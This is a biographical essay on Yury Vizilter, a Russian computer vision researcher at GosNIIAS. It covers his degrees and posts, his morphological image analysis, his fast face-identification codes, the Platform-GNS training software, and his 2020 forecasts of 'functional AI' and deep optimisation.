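# Yury Vizilter: His Career in Computer Vision and How He Came to Speak on Strong AI

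## Education, degrees and posts at GosNIIAS

Yury Valentinovich Vizilter (Юрий Валентинович Визильтер, also spelled Visilter; born 1970) is a Russian computer vision scientist who has made his career at GosNIIAS, the State Research Institute of Aviation Systems in Moscow. His statements on AI are of interest because he worked as an engineer of image recognition at a state aviation and defence institute before he began to speak about AI with general human abilities.

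GosNIIAS works for both aviation and the military, although in 2001 a magazine profile, Russian Life's *Yuri Visilter, scientist*, placed it among Russia's "leading, former defense contractors". Vizilter's slides *Глубокое обучение и глубокая оптимизация* ("Deep Learning and Deep Optimization"), which he showed at HSE University in Moscow on 21 January 2020, describe a 2016 GosNIIAS program that picks out armoured vehicles, aircraft, trucks, cars and people in real time. They also describe a 2018 prototype that found and recognised targets automatically, running at five frames per second on a Russian processor. By 2019 the institute was finishing a version for a newer chip, at 60 frames per second or more. Another project, planned for 2018 to 2020, was to produce Russian software for training such recognition programs. Vizilter's reasons were that foreign packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow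 could not be certified as free of hidden functions and did not support Russian sensors and processors.

The institute also does civilian work. Vizilter's slides for a national conference on control problems in June 2024, *Многомодальные системы анализа и синтеза информации в задачах управления подвижными объектами* ("Multimodal Systems for Analysing and Synthesising Information in the Control of Moving Objects") (Vizilter, 2024), list smarter on-board systems for civil aircraft, image analysis for flight control, and networks of sensors carried by drones and robots. In November 2025, the institute's general director, Sergei Khokhlov, told a congress of young scientists that aircraft control had entered a stage of "intellectualization". According to www1.ru's *From Automation to Intellectualization* (2025), he meant that on-board and ground systems would now make some decisions themselves.

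### Computer vision, deep networks and strong AI

Computer vision is the automatic extraction of information from images. Russian engineers also call it "technical vision" or "machine vision", so those terms appear in Vizilter's job titles. His conference slides divide the work into levels. The lowest level is pixels, with their position, brightness and colour. The next is features (points, lines, corners, contours and texture), followed by objects, which a program has to find and outline, and then the scene, where it has to work out how the objects relate and what is happening. Given a photograph of a street, a program working on pixels might remove noise, one working on objects might find a car and a pedestrian, and one working on the scene might report that the car is turning across the pedestrian's path. Vizilter adds a top level for tasks in which the program also needs a model of the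 world.

A deep neural network is a many-layered model whose internal weights are adjustable numbers. The kind that changed computer vision is the convolutional network, in which each artificial neuron looks at a small neighbourhood of the image. Vizilter's 2020 slides explain it in two steps. The first is what the network does: layer by layer, it assembles complex patterns from simple ones. To show this he used pictures that the researchers Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2014, of the image fragments to which neurons at five successive levels respond. The second is how the network learns. It receives an example and produces an output, and the training program compares that output with the correct answer. The derivative of the error then determines how each weight changes. In the simplest version of the rule,

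$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $w$ is a weight, $E$ the error and $\eta$ a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight would raise the error, the weight goes down a little. Repeated over a great many examples, this makes the errors small. Nobody writes the rules of assembly by hand, and for Vizilter this was the one remarkable thing about these networks.

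Strong AI, also called general AI or AGI, means AI with the general range of human mental abilities. A program that can only recognise aircraft is far from strong AI, even if it does so better than any person. The term belongs to the later part of Vizilter's career. The outline of his talk at HSE University on 4 June 2024, *Актуальные тенденции и результаты в области компьютерного зрения, генерации данных* ("Current Trends and Results in Computer Vision, Data Generation..."), lists it on the same line as agents built on large language models, which are networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

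### From the Moscow Aviation Institute to the laboratory

Vizilter was born in 1970. The biographical notes to three of his papers give that year, including the note to Vizilter, Vygolov and Zheltov (2021), *Сравнение статистических оценок свойств различных морфологических фильтров* ("Comparison of Statistical Properties of Various Morphological Filters"). It also fits a 2001 Russian Life article, which said he had just turned 31. *Vizilter Yury Valentinovich*, his entry in the Steklov Mathematical Institute's Math-Net.Ru database of mathematicians, gives 1982. That cannot be right, because he graduated from the Moscow Aviation Institute in 1992, when he would have been nine or ten, and he would have taken his first research degree at about fifteen. The source of the database's date is unknown.

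As a student he also worked as a laboratory technician at the Moscow Aviation Institute. He graduated in the year of "shock therapy", Russia's abrupt move to a market economy, when many of his fellow students were starting to trade in imported computers. He accepted a position at GosNIIAS, which was short of money. The government was vaguely promising that "conversion", the switch of defence institutes to civilian work, would one day make the institute rich.

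By 2001 he headed its Laboratory for Computer and Machine Vision, an appointment Russian Life described as recent. He had a staff of fifteen and more than 30 scientific publications. One of his subordinates, Yuri Tyuflin, was the only Russian holder of the Brock Medal, an award in photogrammetry (taking measurements from photographs). Tyuflin was also a doctor of sciences, a degree Vizilter would not earn for another eight years.

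Border guards at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport were already using the laboratory's software routinely to read the text in Russians' passports for foreign travel. The team also wrote programs that recognised barcodes and interpreted X-ray images, for hospitals and industry. This work came well before the deep networks described above, whose breakthrough in image recognition Vizilter dates to 2011.

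About six months before the profile appeared, a private company had tried to hire him away for $2,500 a month. At GosNIIAS he earned about $300, plus a percentage of the contract work that private customers ordered from the institute. He told Russian Life that he refused because the company did only applied development and no basic research. He estimated that a new scientific result takes at least a year to reach practical use, and at GosNIIAS he could work on both research and applications. He is the only source for the story of the offer, and the profile is an admiring one that ranks him among the world's most renowned experts in his field, though he was 31 and had some thirty papers. Still, the reason he gave is consistent with his later work, since he stayed at GosNIIAS and wrote a theoretical dissertation.

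### Degrees and the title "Professor of the RAS"

Russia has two research degrees where most countries have one. The lower degree, the candidate of sciences, roughly matches a PhD. A footnote on HSE University's *Alexey Kaperko*, a staff page for another scholar, puts it at level 8 of the international classification of education, "doctoral or equivalent". The higher degree, the doctor of sciences, requires a second dissertation, usually many years later. Each degree also names a branch of science, such as technical sciences or physico-mathematical sciences.

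To get either degree, the author defends a dissertation before a council, and official opponents from outside assess it. Vizilter himself was one of two opponents for a candidate's dissertation at Moscow State University, with the defence set for 16 June 2017, according to the title page of its printed summary, *Морфологические методы идентификации объектов со случайно изменяющейся формой по их изображениям* ("Morphological Methods for Identifying Objects of Randomly Changing Shape from Their Images") (Zubyuk, 2017).

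Vizilter became a candidate of technical sciences in 1997, according to the biographical note in Vizilter and colleagues. The subject of his candidate dissertation and the institution where he defended it are unknown. Zubyuk cites Vizilter's second dissertation in a footnote as *Theory and Methods of Morphological Image Analysis* (GosNIIAS, 2009). Morphological image analysis is a family of methods that compare images by the shape of their regions and disregard the brightness of each region. It was the centre of Vizilter's research for years and part of the background to his textbooks.

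The sources disagree about the branch of Vizilter's doctorate. Zubyuk's footnote, Vizilter's own slides from 2020 and 2024, and the Math-Net.Ru entry all list it as physico-mathematical sciences. But the note to a second 2021 paper by the same three authors, *Морфологический анализ мозаичных форм с направленными отношениями* ("Morphological Analysis of Mosaic Shapes with Directed Relationships"), describes him as a doctor of technical sciences. The journal received both papers on 4 December 2020.

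Physico-mathematical is almost certainly correct, because the footnote cites the dissertation itself, while the biographical notes are unreliable about degrees. The notes to Vizilter's earlier paper *Морфлеты* ("Morphlets", 2015) list his co-author Sergey Zheltov as a doctor of physico-mathematical sciences in the Russian text and of technical sciences in the English one. The publication counts in these notes also call for caution. Vizilter's rises from more than 80 works in 2015 to more than 200 in 2021, which would mean some 120 new works in six years, while Zheltov's is "more than 200" both times.

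"Professor of the RAS" is an honorary title that the Russian Academy of Sciences gives to researchers. It does not mean that the holder has a university chair, and it does not make the holder a member of the Academy. Membership has two ranks, corresponding member and full member. Zheltov, for example, was a corresponding member in the 2015 note and a full member by 2021. Vizilter does not appear in either rank.

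The year he received the title is uncertain. It is missing from the 2015 note and from Zubyuk's title page of 2017, and its earliest dated appearance is on Vizilter's slides of January 2020. That suggests an award between mid-2017 and the start of 2020. It is only a suggestion, since Zubyuk's title page might have left out an honorary title. (It does print "professor" after the name of the other opponent, who held a university post.)

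### From head of subdivision to director

English-language descriptions of Vizilter usually call him a "head of department" at GosNIIAS. The phrase is a translation, and by now probably an outdated one. These are the posts for which there is a date:

| Date | Post at GosNIIAS | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Head of the Laboratory for Computer and Machine Vision | Russian Life |
| 2015 | Head of subdivision | Vizilter |
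| June 2017 | Head of subdivision | Zubyuk |
| January 2020 | Head of subdivision 3000 | Vizilter |
| 2021 | Head of subdivision | Vizilter and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Director for his field and head of the research complex "Artificial Intelligence and Technical Vision" | Vizilter |

From 2015 or earlier until at least 2021, Vizilter was *начальник подразделения*, literally "head of subdivision". The common description "head of department" comes from the English versions of the author notes and refers to the same job as "head of subdivision 3000". The post was fairly senior. In 2021 Vizilter had a deputy, Oleg Vygolov, and the institute also had smaller units called sectors, one of them under Vladimir Gorbatsevich, a frequent co-author. It is unclear whether the laboratory of 2001 grew into subdivision 3000 or Vizilter moved from one to the other.

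Vizilter's title changed to "director" at some point between 2021 and June 2024. In the same years the institute's legal form changed from a federal state unitary enterprise to a federal autonomous institution. The new title may have come with that reorganisation, though no source connects the two. It means director for one field of research. The head of the whole institute is the general director, a post that Zheltov held in 2015 and Khokhlov in late 2025. Vizilter ran a vision laboratory in 2001, and by 2024 the name of his unit listed "artificial intelligence" first and vision second.

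The slides of 20 June 2024 are the latest dated evidence of his post. His position in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed. A Math-Net.Ru page with a 2025 copyright line lists GosNIIAS as his organisation, but it names no post and is the same entry that gives his birth year as 1982.

Teaching is the least documented part of Vizilter's career. He has no confirmed post at the Moscow Aviation Institute or the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), where one might expect it, and biographical notes and title slides from 2015 to 2024 name GosNIIAS as his only employer. He may still have lectured part-time, which such notes often omit, and a 2010 book he wrote with Zheltov and others is subtitled "a course of lectures and practical exercises". He has also spoken to university audiences. Besides the two HSE seminars, he gave a guest talk, *Актуальные тенденции в области компьютерного зрения и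 искусственного интеллекта* (2024) ("Current Trends in Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence"), at a seminar of MIPT's applied mathematics school on 10 October 2024.

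## Research and textbooks on image analysis

Vizilter's 2009 dissertation was on morphological image analysis, which compares images by their layout. The pixels in two pictures of the same place rarely match, because the sun moves, clouds come over, and an infrared camera may show a hot roof as bright where an ordinary camera shows it as dark. The layout usually stays the same, with the roof still a rectangle beside a road. Vizilter took the approach from Yuri Pyt'ev, and Russian authors call it "Pyt'ev morphology".

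The name can be confusing, because "morphology" more commonly means something else in image processing. Leonid Mestetskiy's 2023 programme for a course at Moscow State University, for example, has a topic on morphological transformations, whose basic operations are dilation, which swells the regions of an image, and erosion, which shrinks them. Pyt'ev's method leaves the regions unchanged and measures how well a second image fits them.

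### Comparing images by shape

Start with an image cut into regions of constant brightness. Its shape $F$ is the set of regions, without the brightness values. To compare a second image $g$ with $F$, a program replaces each pixel of $g$ with the average of $g$ over the region where that pixel lies. The result, written $P_F g$, is the projection of $g$ onto $F$. Of all the images that are constant on each region of $F$, it is the closest to $g$ in the least-squares sense. The program then subtracts the overall mean from both images and computes

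$$K = \frac{\lVert P_F g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. $K$ runs from 0 (no fit) to 1 (a perfect fit).

For example, an image might have four pixels with brightness 2, 4, 7 and 9, and $F$ might consist of two regions, pixels {1, 2} and pixels {3, 4}. The regional averages are 3 and 8, so the projection is (3, 3, 8, 8). Subtracting the overall mean, 5.5, changes $g$ to (−3.5, −1.5, 1.5, 3.5), whose squares add up to 29, and the projection to (−2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5), whose squares add up to 25. So $K = \sqrt{25/29} \approx 0.93$. The two regions account for 25/29, or about 86%, of the variation in brightness.

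The regions {1, 3} and {2, 4} have averages of 4.5 and 6.5, and $K$ falls to $\sqrt{4/29} \approx 0.37$. This match is worse than chance, because randomly shuffling the four values gives an average $K^2$ of one third, which corresponds to a $K$ of about 0.58.

Repainting the image as (8, 8, 3, 3) swaps its dark and light halves. The new image still scores exactly 1 on the first partition, because it is constant on each region and the averaging changes nothing. An ordinary pixel-by-pixel correlation between (3, 3, 8, 8) and (8, 8, 3, 3) is −1, the worst possible value. The method tolerates changes of lighting or sensor because they often change the brightness of regions without moving their borders.

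The drawback of this tolerance is that $K$ rises as the regions get smaller, whether or not they are meaningful. Splitting the first region in two, which gives {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, raises the score from 0.93 to 0.96, and if each pixel is its own region, every image scores 1. A high score is therefore informative only when $F$ has far fewer regions than the image has pixels. The measure also depends on which image supplies the shape. Projecting (2, 4, 7, 9) onto the shape of (3, 3, 8, 8) gives 0.93, but the reverse gives 1 because the pixels of (2, 4, 7, 9) all differ, so each forms its own region.

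The projection can also locate a change. Suppose a later picture of the two-region scene is (8, 8, 3, 9). Its projection is (8, 8, 6, 6), and subtracting that from the picture leaves (0, 0, −3, 3). The method ignores the first region's change from dark to light because the region is still uniform. The nonzero values mark the second region, which is no longer uniform. Vizilter worked on this problem for years with Oleg Vygolov and others at GosNIIAS. Math-Net.Ru lists their 2016 paper on detecting changes in segmented images and a 2018 one on finding differences between images, along with a 2016 paper on data processing for the navigation and control of drones. An obvious use for a method of this kind is matching a drone's camera view to a stored picture from another season.

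His international morphological work includes a 2015 paper on verifying scanned handwritten signatures by their morphological features, listed among his conference papers in *Yury Vizilter*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp. He wrote it with B. H. Shekar, R. K. Bharathi, Josef Kittler and Mestetskiy, who also wrote the Moscow course programme.

### Morphlets and mosaic shapes

A traditional detector finds objects in an image by sliding a small window across it and checking at each position whether the object is inside. To find objects of different sizes, it repeats the search on features computed at several scales, known as a feature pyramid. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a window that moves ten pixels at a time has about 10,000 positions at a single scale.

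In *Object detection in images using morphlet descriptions*, Vizilter, Gorbatcevich and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to detect objects without the windows or the pyramid. Their program describes the image as a tree of "morphlets", a name presumably modelled on "wavelet", a mathematical tool for describing a signal at several scales. According to their abstract, the method detects different kinds of objects robustly and needs no training. As it detects objects, it also divides the image roughly into regions, and a later stage can use this preliminary segmentation for recognition.

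The abstract gives no figure to support "robustly", so it is hard to tell how well the method did against trained detectors. A program with no training can detect that something stands out from its surroundings, but it cannot identify it as a truck. In his 2020 slides, Vizilter listed "fast pre-detection" among the things that deep networks for object recognition still needed. Morphlets could have filled that gap, but this is a guess, as no source connects the two.

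Vizilter kept working on morphology while he worked on neural networks. The journal *Computer Optics* received the morphlet paper on 17 December 2016, less than four weeks after the group's neural-network paper on faces, described below. The same Russian Science Foundation grant supported both papers.

He returned to morphology in his two 2021 papers with Vygolov and Zheltov. Both concern mosaic shapes, which are images made up of regions like tiles. The first compares the statistical properties of several morphological filters, where a filter is any operation that, like the projection above, simplifies an image. These properties matter because real images are noisy, and averaging reduces noise more in large regions than in small ones. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts independent random noise by a factor of ten, while averaging over four pixels only halves it.

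The second paper adds directed relationships between the regions, which hold in only one direction, as "brighter than" does. In the basic method, (3, 3, 8, 8) and (8, 8, 3, 3) have the same shape. This is useful when the sensor changes, but it is a problem when the order matters, for instance if a shadow should always be darker than the ground around it. A description that also records relations between regions can distinguish such cases.

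### The textbooks

Vizilter's two main textbooks predate the rise of deep networks. The first, from 2007, covers digital image processing with examples in LabVIEW IMAQ Vision. LabVIEW is a graphical programming environment in which the user draws a program as blocks joined by wires, and IMAQ Vision is its library for images. The book would suit engineers who want a working inspection system, such as one that measures parts on a conveyor belt, without writing every routine themselves.

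The second is the 2010 lecture course *Обработка и анализ изображений в задачах машинного зрения* ("Image Processing and Analysis in Machine Vision Tasks"), which he wrote with Zheltov, Bondarenko, Ososkov and Morzhin. The practical exercises mentioned in its subtitle suggest that it was meant for students. The detailed contents and intended readership of both books are unconfirmed, as is the first book's full author list.

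It is also unclear how widely universities used these books. The only relevant reading list found, Mestetskiy's, includes no book by Vizilter, although the two had published together. Mestetskiy recommends Russian translations of standard American textbooks by Gonzalez and Woods and by Shapiro and Stockman, and his own monograph on shapes and skeletons. One syllabus, written thirteen years after the second book appeared, is weak evidence about that book's earlier use. It does show that older image-analysis methods were still taught, since only two of the course's 36 lecture hours were on neural networks and image recognition.

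### Faces as short binary codes

Vizilter's turn to neural networks is easiest to follow in his work on faces. According to dblp, he, Vladimir Gorbatsevich, Andrey Vorotnikov and Nikita Kostromov presented a face identification method in 2016 at a workshop of CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. *Real-time face identification via CNN and boosted hashing forest* (Vizilter, Gorbatcevich et al., 2017) described the method in Russian. All four researchers also wrote a chapter for a Springer book on biometrics, *Real-Time Face Identification via Multi-convolutional Neural Network and Boosted Hashing Forest* (2017).

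A convolutional network can turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, such that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Comparing these lists takes time, and a system that looks for one face among millions has to make many comparisons. To speed up the search, the group converted each list into a string of ones and zeros. Processors can compare two such strings extremely fast by computing their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. For example, the Hamming distance between 10110 and 10011 is 2.

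The group first trained a network to sort about 400,000 photographs by person. They took the design from another researcher, Xiang Wu, and split each of its layers into several simpler ones to reduce the number of multiplications. Then they removed the final layer, which was used to identify the person, and kept the 256 numbers from the layer below as a description of the face.

Next came the coding. Each bit answers one yes-or-no question about the description $x$:

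$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot x + t > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $w$ and the threshold $t$ define a flat boundary, and the bit records which side the face falls on. To find a good boundary, the training program randomly picks two faces of different people, takes the direction from one to the other as $w$, and tries different values of $t$. It repeats this with other pairs, keeps the best boundary, and moves to the next bit.

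"Best" means, first, that photographs of one person get similar codes and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones, which a system needs to verify that a traveller matches a passport. Second, for identification, the right person must come out closer than any stranger, so the group gave pairs in the wrong order four times the weight of pairs in the right order. In the fuller version of the method, the questions form small trees in which each answer decides the next question, and a collection of these trees is the "forest" of the title.

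They tested the codes on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs taken outside the laboratory. In his 2020 slides Vizilter gave rounded results, which differ a little from those the group had published:

| Code length | Accuracy, slides | Accuracy, published | Comparisons per second, slides | Comparisons per second, published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bits | about 0.95 | 0.963 | about 200 million | 195 million |
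| 2,000 bits | about 0.987 | 0.981 | about 30 million | 27.9 million |

The speeds agree, but the accuracies differ slightly. Rounding cannot explain the differences, since the slide's accuracy figure is too low for the short code and too high for the long one. The slide is labelled 2015, so its figures may come from an earlier version of the program.

The long code did better than the network's original output, which was 8,192 bits long and scored 0.975 with the better of two standard comparison methods. Although the coding stage discarded information, it had its own training on pairs of faces and could learn which differences matter. On the harder task of ranking the right person first, Vizilter and colleagues reported 93% for the forest with seven-bit trees, against 89.9% for the basic network. The program could produce more than 40 codes a second on an ordinary Core i7 processor.

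Even in 2016, the main strengths of the GosNIIAS group's method were compactness and speed, not accuracy. Other teams had already passed 99.5% on LFW by combining several networks, each trained on a different part of the face. The group's method reached 96% with 200 bits, or 25 bytes, per face, while an earlier method had needed 1,000 bits. According to Vizilter, the group's face recognition technology also won a 2015 contest for the best in Russia, run by the Foundation for Advanced Research Projects, a state body that funds defence research.

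In his June 2024 slides, Vizilter described convolutional networks as dominating computer vision until 2020, when transformers, a design from language processing, began to enter the field. A transformer cuts the image into fragments and compares every fragment with every other, so doubling the number of fragments quadruples the work. He noted that this makes transformers much slower than convolutional networks unless the comparisons are limited to nearby fragments. The group's concern with speed in convolutional networks therefore applied to transformers too.

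### Platform-GNS

The group trained its face network with Caffe, a foreign software package. GosNIIAS set out to replace Caffe and other foreign packages with its own training software, *Платформа-ГНС* ("Platform-GNS", where GNS is the Russian abbreviation for "deep neural networks"), which the Ministry of Industry and Trade commissioned. According to an undated description written while a pilot version was still in testing, the platform was intended for developing programs that recognise objects on the ground from future aircraft.

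Part of this work was for defence. The description lists use in the defence industry among the platform's advantages. In 2020 Vizilter hoped that easier tools would multiply the number of developers and bring neural networks into military equipment on a large scale.

The platform handles every step from preparing training data to running the finished network on a device. It comes with ready-made solutions for twelve types of vision problem, such as detecting objects, following them through a video and removing blur. Beginners can train one of these in a few steps. More experienced users assemble a network from blocks on the screen, and experts write their own in Python.

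Which Russian processors it supports is less clear. The description promises support for all Russian hardware that runs neural networks, but names no chips. The best clue is in Vizilter's slides, which list the two processors that ran the institute's own recognition programs: the NM6407, on a board from the Russian company Module, and its successor, the NM6408. He said the second solution was 32 times as fast as the first, but the frame rates he gave show only that it was at least 12 times as fast. He also expected three more Russian neural processors from 2020 onwards.

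The description is similarly loose about security. It calls the source code "fully certified" as free of hidden functions in one place, but only checkable for them in another. The platform also lets users add outside deep learning libraries, which a certificate for the platform's own code would presumably not cover.

In the latest report on the platform, on 4 October 2024, www1.ru cited the Moscow Aviation Institute's press service on a second generation. Boris Vishnyakov, who headed the AI and data analysis department at GosNIIAS and had co-written the morphlet paper, said that more than 40 Russian organisations were using the platform. The figure comes from the developer, and he did not say how many of them used it regularly. Vizilter presented the project in 2020, but his part in designing it is undocumented.

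The developers also planned to support large language models for chatbots and smart assistants, but it is not known whether they have done so.

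## Forecasts of "functional AI" up to 2020

By January 2020, GosNIIAS had deep networks that recognised faces and vehicles. In a talk at HSE University on 21 January, Vizilter forecast that deep networks would soon lead to what he called "functional AI". He expected a further step, "deep optimisation", to then extend their use to almost every area of engineering and the economy.

This is the first time he is known to have discussed AI beyond vision. On 13 December 2018, Vizilter had given a 50-minute talk at Tomsk State University on the current state and prospects of computer vision and deep learning. He may well have discussed AI in general there, but it is not in the talk's title.

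### Functional AI and its two "houses"

Vizilter defined functional AI as hardware and software that can automatically perform useful functions that only people could perform before. Taken literally, this definition is broad enough that it would include a pocket calculator and the passport reader that his laboratory supplied to Sheremetyevo airport before 2001.

He made the definition more specific with the example of a robot, which needs five skills: navigation, processing of sensor data such as images, machine learning, control (including planning and games), and reasoning from stored knowledge. Judging by the slides, he thought functional AI would arrive when machines could compete with people in all five. In a forecast for video surveillance, he likewise reserved the term "AI" for systems that would describe events to the operator in detail or make decisions themselves, and did not apply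 it to face recognition.

As of 2000, he divided the field into two "houses" with a solid wall between them. AI-1 models human reasoning with logic, theorem proving and expert systems, but it does not learn. AI-2, which includes neural networks, analyses data and learns from it but does not reason. For example, an AI-1 program can conclude that a truck must leave a runway before an aircraft lands, but only if someone has entered the rule that vehicles must clear the runway and the fact that the truck is on it. An AI-2 program can learn from thousands of photographs to spot the truck, but it cannot work out that the truck must move.

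The division fairly describes what most people in the field did, but there were exceptions even then. Since the early 1990s, researchers in inductive logic programming had been writing programs that learned logical rules from examples.

### Why recognition was not enough

Vizilter asked why "the future" had not arrived in 2015, when, in his view, deep networks could already handle every task in computer vision. He answered that a recognition network only links a stimulus to a response, such as a pattern of pixels to the label "truck". It has no structural model of the scene, meaning a record of the objects, their relations and how those relations change.

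He illustrated this with a 2014 paper by Yassine Kazi Tani and colleagues, whose surveillance program used rules to detect groups of people walking, running, merging and splitting. If a frame shows two groups ten metres apart, they might be about to merge or might have just split. A network that processes one frame at a time cannot distinguish these cases, but a program that keeps a model of the scene can check whether the groups were further apart a moment earlier.

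A scene model can be used to answer many questions that nobody planned for. A network that takes several frames at once could learn "merging" as one more pattern, but it would need new training for each new question, such as which group was larger before they met.

This is why visual question answering, in which a program answers ordinary-language questions about pictures, impressed him. Vizilter pointed to a 2017 system by Justin Johnson and colleagues, tested on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solids. Given the question "How many cubes are left of the red ball?", one network writes a short program to find the red ball, select everything to its left, keep the cubes, and count them. Other networks then carry out these steps on the picture. The explicit steps come from AI-1, while the system learns to write them and carry them out, as in AI-2. The system scored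 higher than people, and Vizilter wrote "2017: AI-1 meets AI-2", with three exclamation marks.

CLEVR has only a handful of shapes and colours, and its questions are built from templates, so beating people on it is weak evidence of how well a system would handle a real street. A more serious problem with his reading is that, in the same year, Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind beat the human score on CLEVR with a network that compared parts of the picture in pairs and wrote no program. Learning systems could apparently answer such questions without AI-1's explicit steps.

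### The forecasts for 2040, 2030 and 2020

In the 2020 talk, Vizilter showed how the expected date of functional AI had moved:

| As seen from | Forecast | His description of the field at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 2040+ | Programs lost badly to people in every area |
| 2015 | 2030+ | Deep learning and computer vision had solved half the tasks |
| 2018 | 2020+ | Everything needed for autonomous systems was available |

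The forecast date for functional AI moved ten years earlier between 2000 and 2015, and another ten years earlier over the next three years. Vizilter attributed the second shift to many additions to deep learning, including logical inference, automatic programming, conversation in natural language and the victory over the Go champion.

All three forecasts come from slides he showed in 2020, so they do not prove what he thought in 2000, 2015 or 2018. No earlier source has him giving these dates. The first two may not have been his own, since he wrote that in 2015 "everyone" was expecting another short "AI winter", a period of falling interest and funding. It is also easy to construct, in hindsight, a series of forecasts whose dates move closer to the present.

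The last forecast is hard to score because "2020+" has no end date and Vizilter named no test that a machine would have to pass. In January 2020 he still described functional AI as something that would come "soon".

On a slide labelled 2018, Vizilter wrote that neural networks still lost to people in military strategy games but would probably start winning in two or three years. On the next slide he reported that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten leading professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in January 2019. (He gave the score as 11 to 1; it was 10 to 1.) If the first slide dates from 2018, his forecast was too cautious. He also expected that from 2025 it might be possible to automate the training of networks completely.

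None of these dates is for strong AI, for which Vizilter gave no date. A drone that finds its way, spots a vehicle and plans a route could meet his standard for functional AI even if it couldn't learn French or draft a contract. He called the on-board AI that was possible from 2020 "weak", in inverted commas, and added that it was not the main thing, because deep networks could do much more for science and engineering.

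### Deep optimisation

By this he meant using deep networks to find the best solution to a problem, such as the best route, design or schedule. He started from the fact that training a network is itself an optimisation problem, since the training program looks for the weights that make the errors smallest. Networks did so well at this that researchers began to try them on other optimisation problems.

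He based the idea on the premises that every mathematical model can be described as a graph (a set of elements joined by links) and that every problem in applied mathematics can be solved as optimisation on a graph. The second premise is too sweeping, because computing an integral, for example, is not naturally a search for a best solution, but graphs do suit road networks, supply chains and electrical circuits.

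The method uses a network that describes each small piece of the graph by a list of numbers, then combines these lists to describe larger pieces until a single list describes the whole graph. Image networks build complex patterns from simple ones in much the same way. The method trains the graph network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to recognize which choices lead to good solutions.

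Vizilter's example was the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Checking every route quickly becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Planners therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good route.

A simple heuristic is to go to the nearest unvisited place. Suppose a driver starts from a depot on a straight road, with customers 2 km east, 8 km east and 3 km west. The driver goes first to the customer 2 km east. The next nearest is the one in the west, 5 km away. From there it is 11 km to the last customer and 8 km home, for a total of 26 km. Serving both eastern customers first takes only 22 km.

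Reinforcement learning can find the better rule because it counts future costs as well as immediate ones. In the simplest case, the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the situation that follows and $a'$ any action available there. Let the reward be minus the distance driven. At the first customer, turning west costs 5 km now and 19 km later, so its value is −24. Continuing east costs 6 km now and 14 km later, so its value is −20, and east is the better choice. A network does not know these values at the start. It estimates them, tries out routes and corrects its estimates. Vizilter noted that specialists in control theory would recognise the scheme, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman.

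Vizilter argued that real problems are usually much easier than the general case because they have regularities. Orders in a city might bunch around railway stations, for instance. He put the travelling salesman problem at the hard end of a scale and a "waiter's problem", which a person can solve at a glance, at the easy end. He placed practical problems in between, with regularities that a person would miss but a network could learn.

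He mistakenly called it proven that no method can find the shortest route in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of cities. The problem is "NP-hard", so such a method would also solve a vast class of other problems in polynomial time. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The mistake doesn't defeat his argument, since NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and he was talking about typical ones. But conventional programs exploit easy cases too. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, without a neural network. To make his case, Vizilter needed to show that learned heuristics beat the best hand-written ones, but the slides include no such comparison. He cited 2019 work by Akash Mittal and colleagues as evidence that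 deep optimisation could handle graphs with millions of nodes, but they were choosing good sets of nodes, which is a different problem from planning a route.

He said there was no ready-made software, because each solution depended heavily on the model of the particular problem, and that training needed a lot of computing power. It also needed a simulator, because a network cannot learn to fly by crashing a million real drones. GosNIIAS was using its own simulation of air defence and drones to plan drone attacks on ground targets and the defence against them. In another project, with the company Android Technics, it was training a humanoid robot to move. The main problem there was a slow simulator, since a million attempts at one second each take more than eleven days.

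### Was the breakthrough in AI or in optimisation?

Vizilter concluded that deep networks had brought a breakthrough in local optimisation, which improves a solution in small steps, but not in AI methods. This is compatible with his forecast because he defined functional AI by what machines do, so it could arrive without a new theory of intelligence.

The claim has some merit, since programs that play Go and programs that prove theorems can both learn by trying steps and receiving a reward for success. Vizilter cited work on theorem proving from 2017 to 2019 and credited deep optimisation with combining AI-2's ability to learn and AI-1's ability to reason. Researchers had also used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, and one team had reduced the number of graphics processors needed for this from 800 to 32. He saw this as methods of control and optimisation moving into AI, although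 people usually described the movement as going the other way.

But the basic method for adjusting the weights was old. Vizilter's own picture of AI-2 in 2000 includes backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error. The strengths he listed for the networks of 2011 onwards were mostly huge training sets, many more layers and a design suited to images, which are advances in data and network design at least as much as in optimisation.

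A low error on the training data is also not enough. A table that stores every training photograph with its label makes no errors on those photographs but is useless for a new one. Optimisation alone does not explain why deep networks do so much better.

Another of his examples also weakens his claim about optimisation. Researchers at Facebook had connected the parts of networks at random, and three of the resulting networks beat ResNet-50, a standard human-designed network. Vizilter wrote that this "blows up" the whole understanding of automated network design. If random wiring does that well, the search for the best wiring, which is itself an optimisation problem, matters less than it seemed. His claim is probably half right, because these systems do have optimisation in common, but it was only part of what made them work.

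### Myths and dangers

Vizilter had opened the talk with the obstacles to adopting AI. In a survey of companies that sold AI software, the top answer was the need to demystify the technology, and he listed six myths that got in the way. Three were that "robots will enslave us", that real AI cannot be created, and that it already exists and has solved everything. The others were that deep networks are only about pictures, that they are complicated and unreliable, and that they are a "black box".

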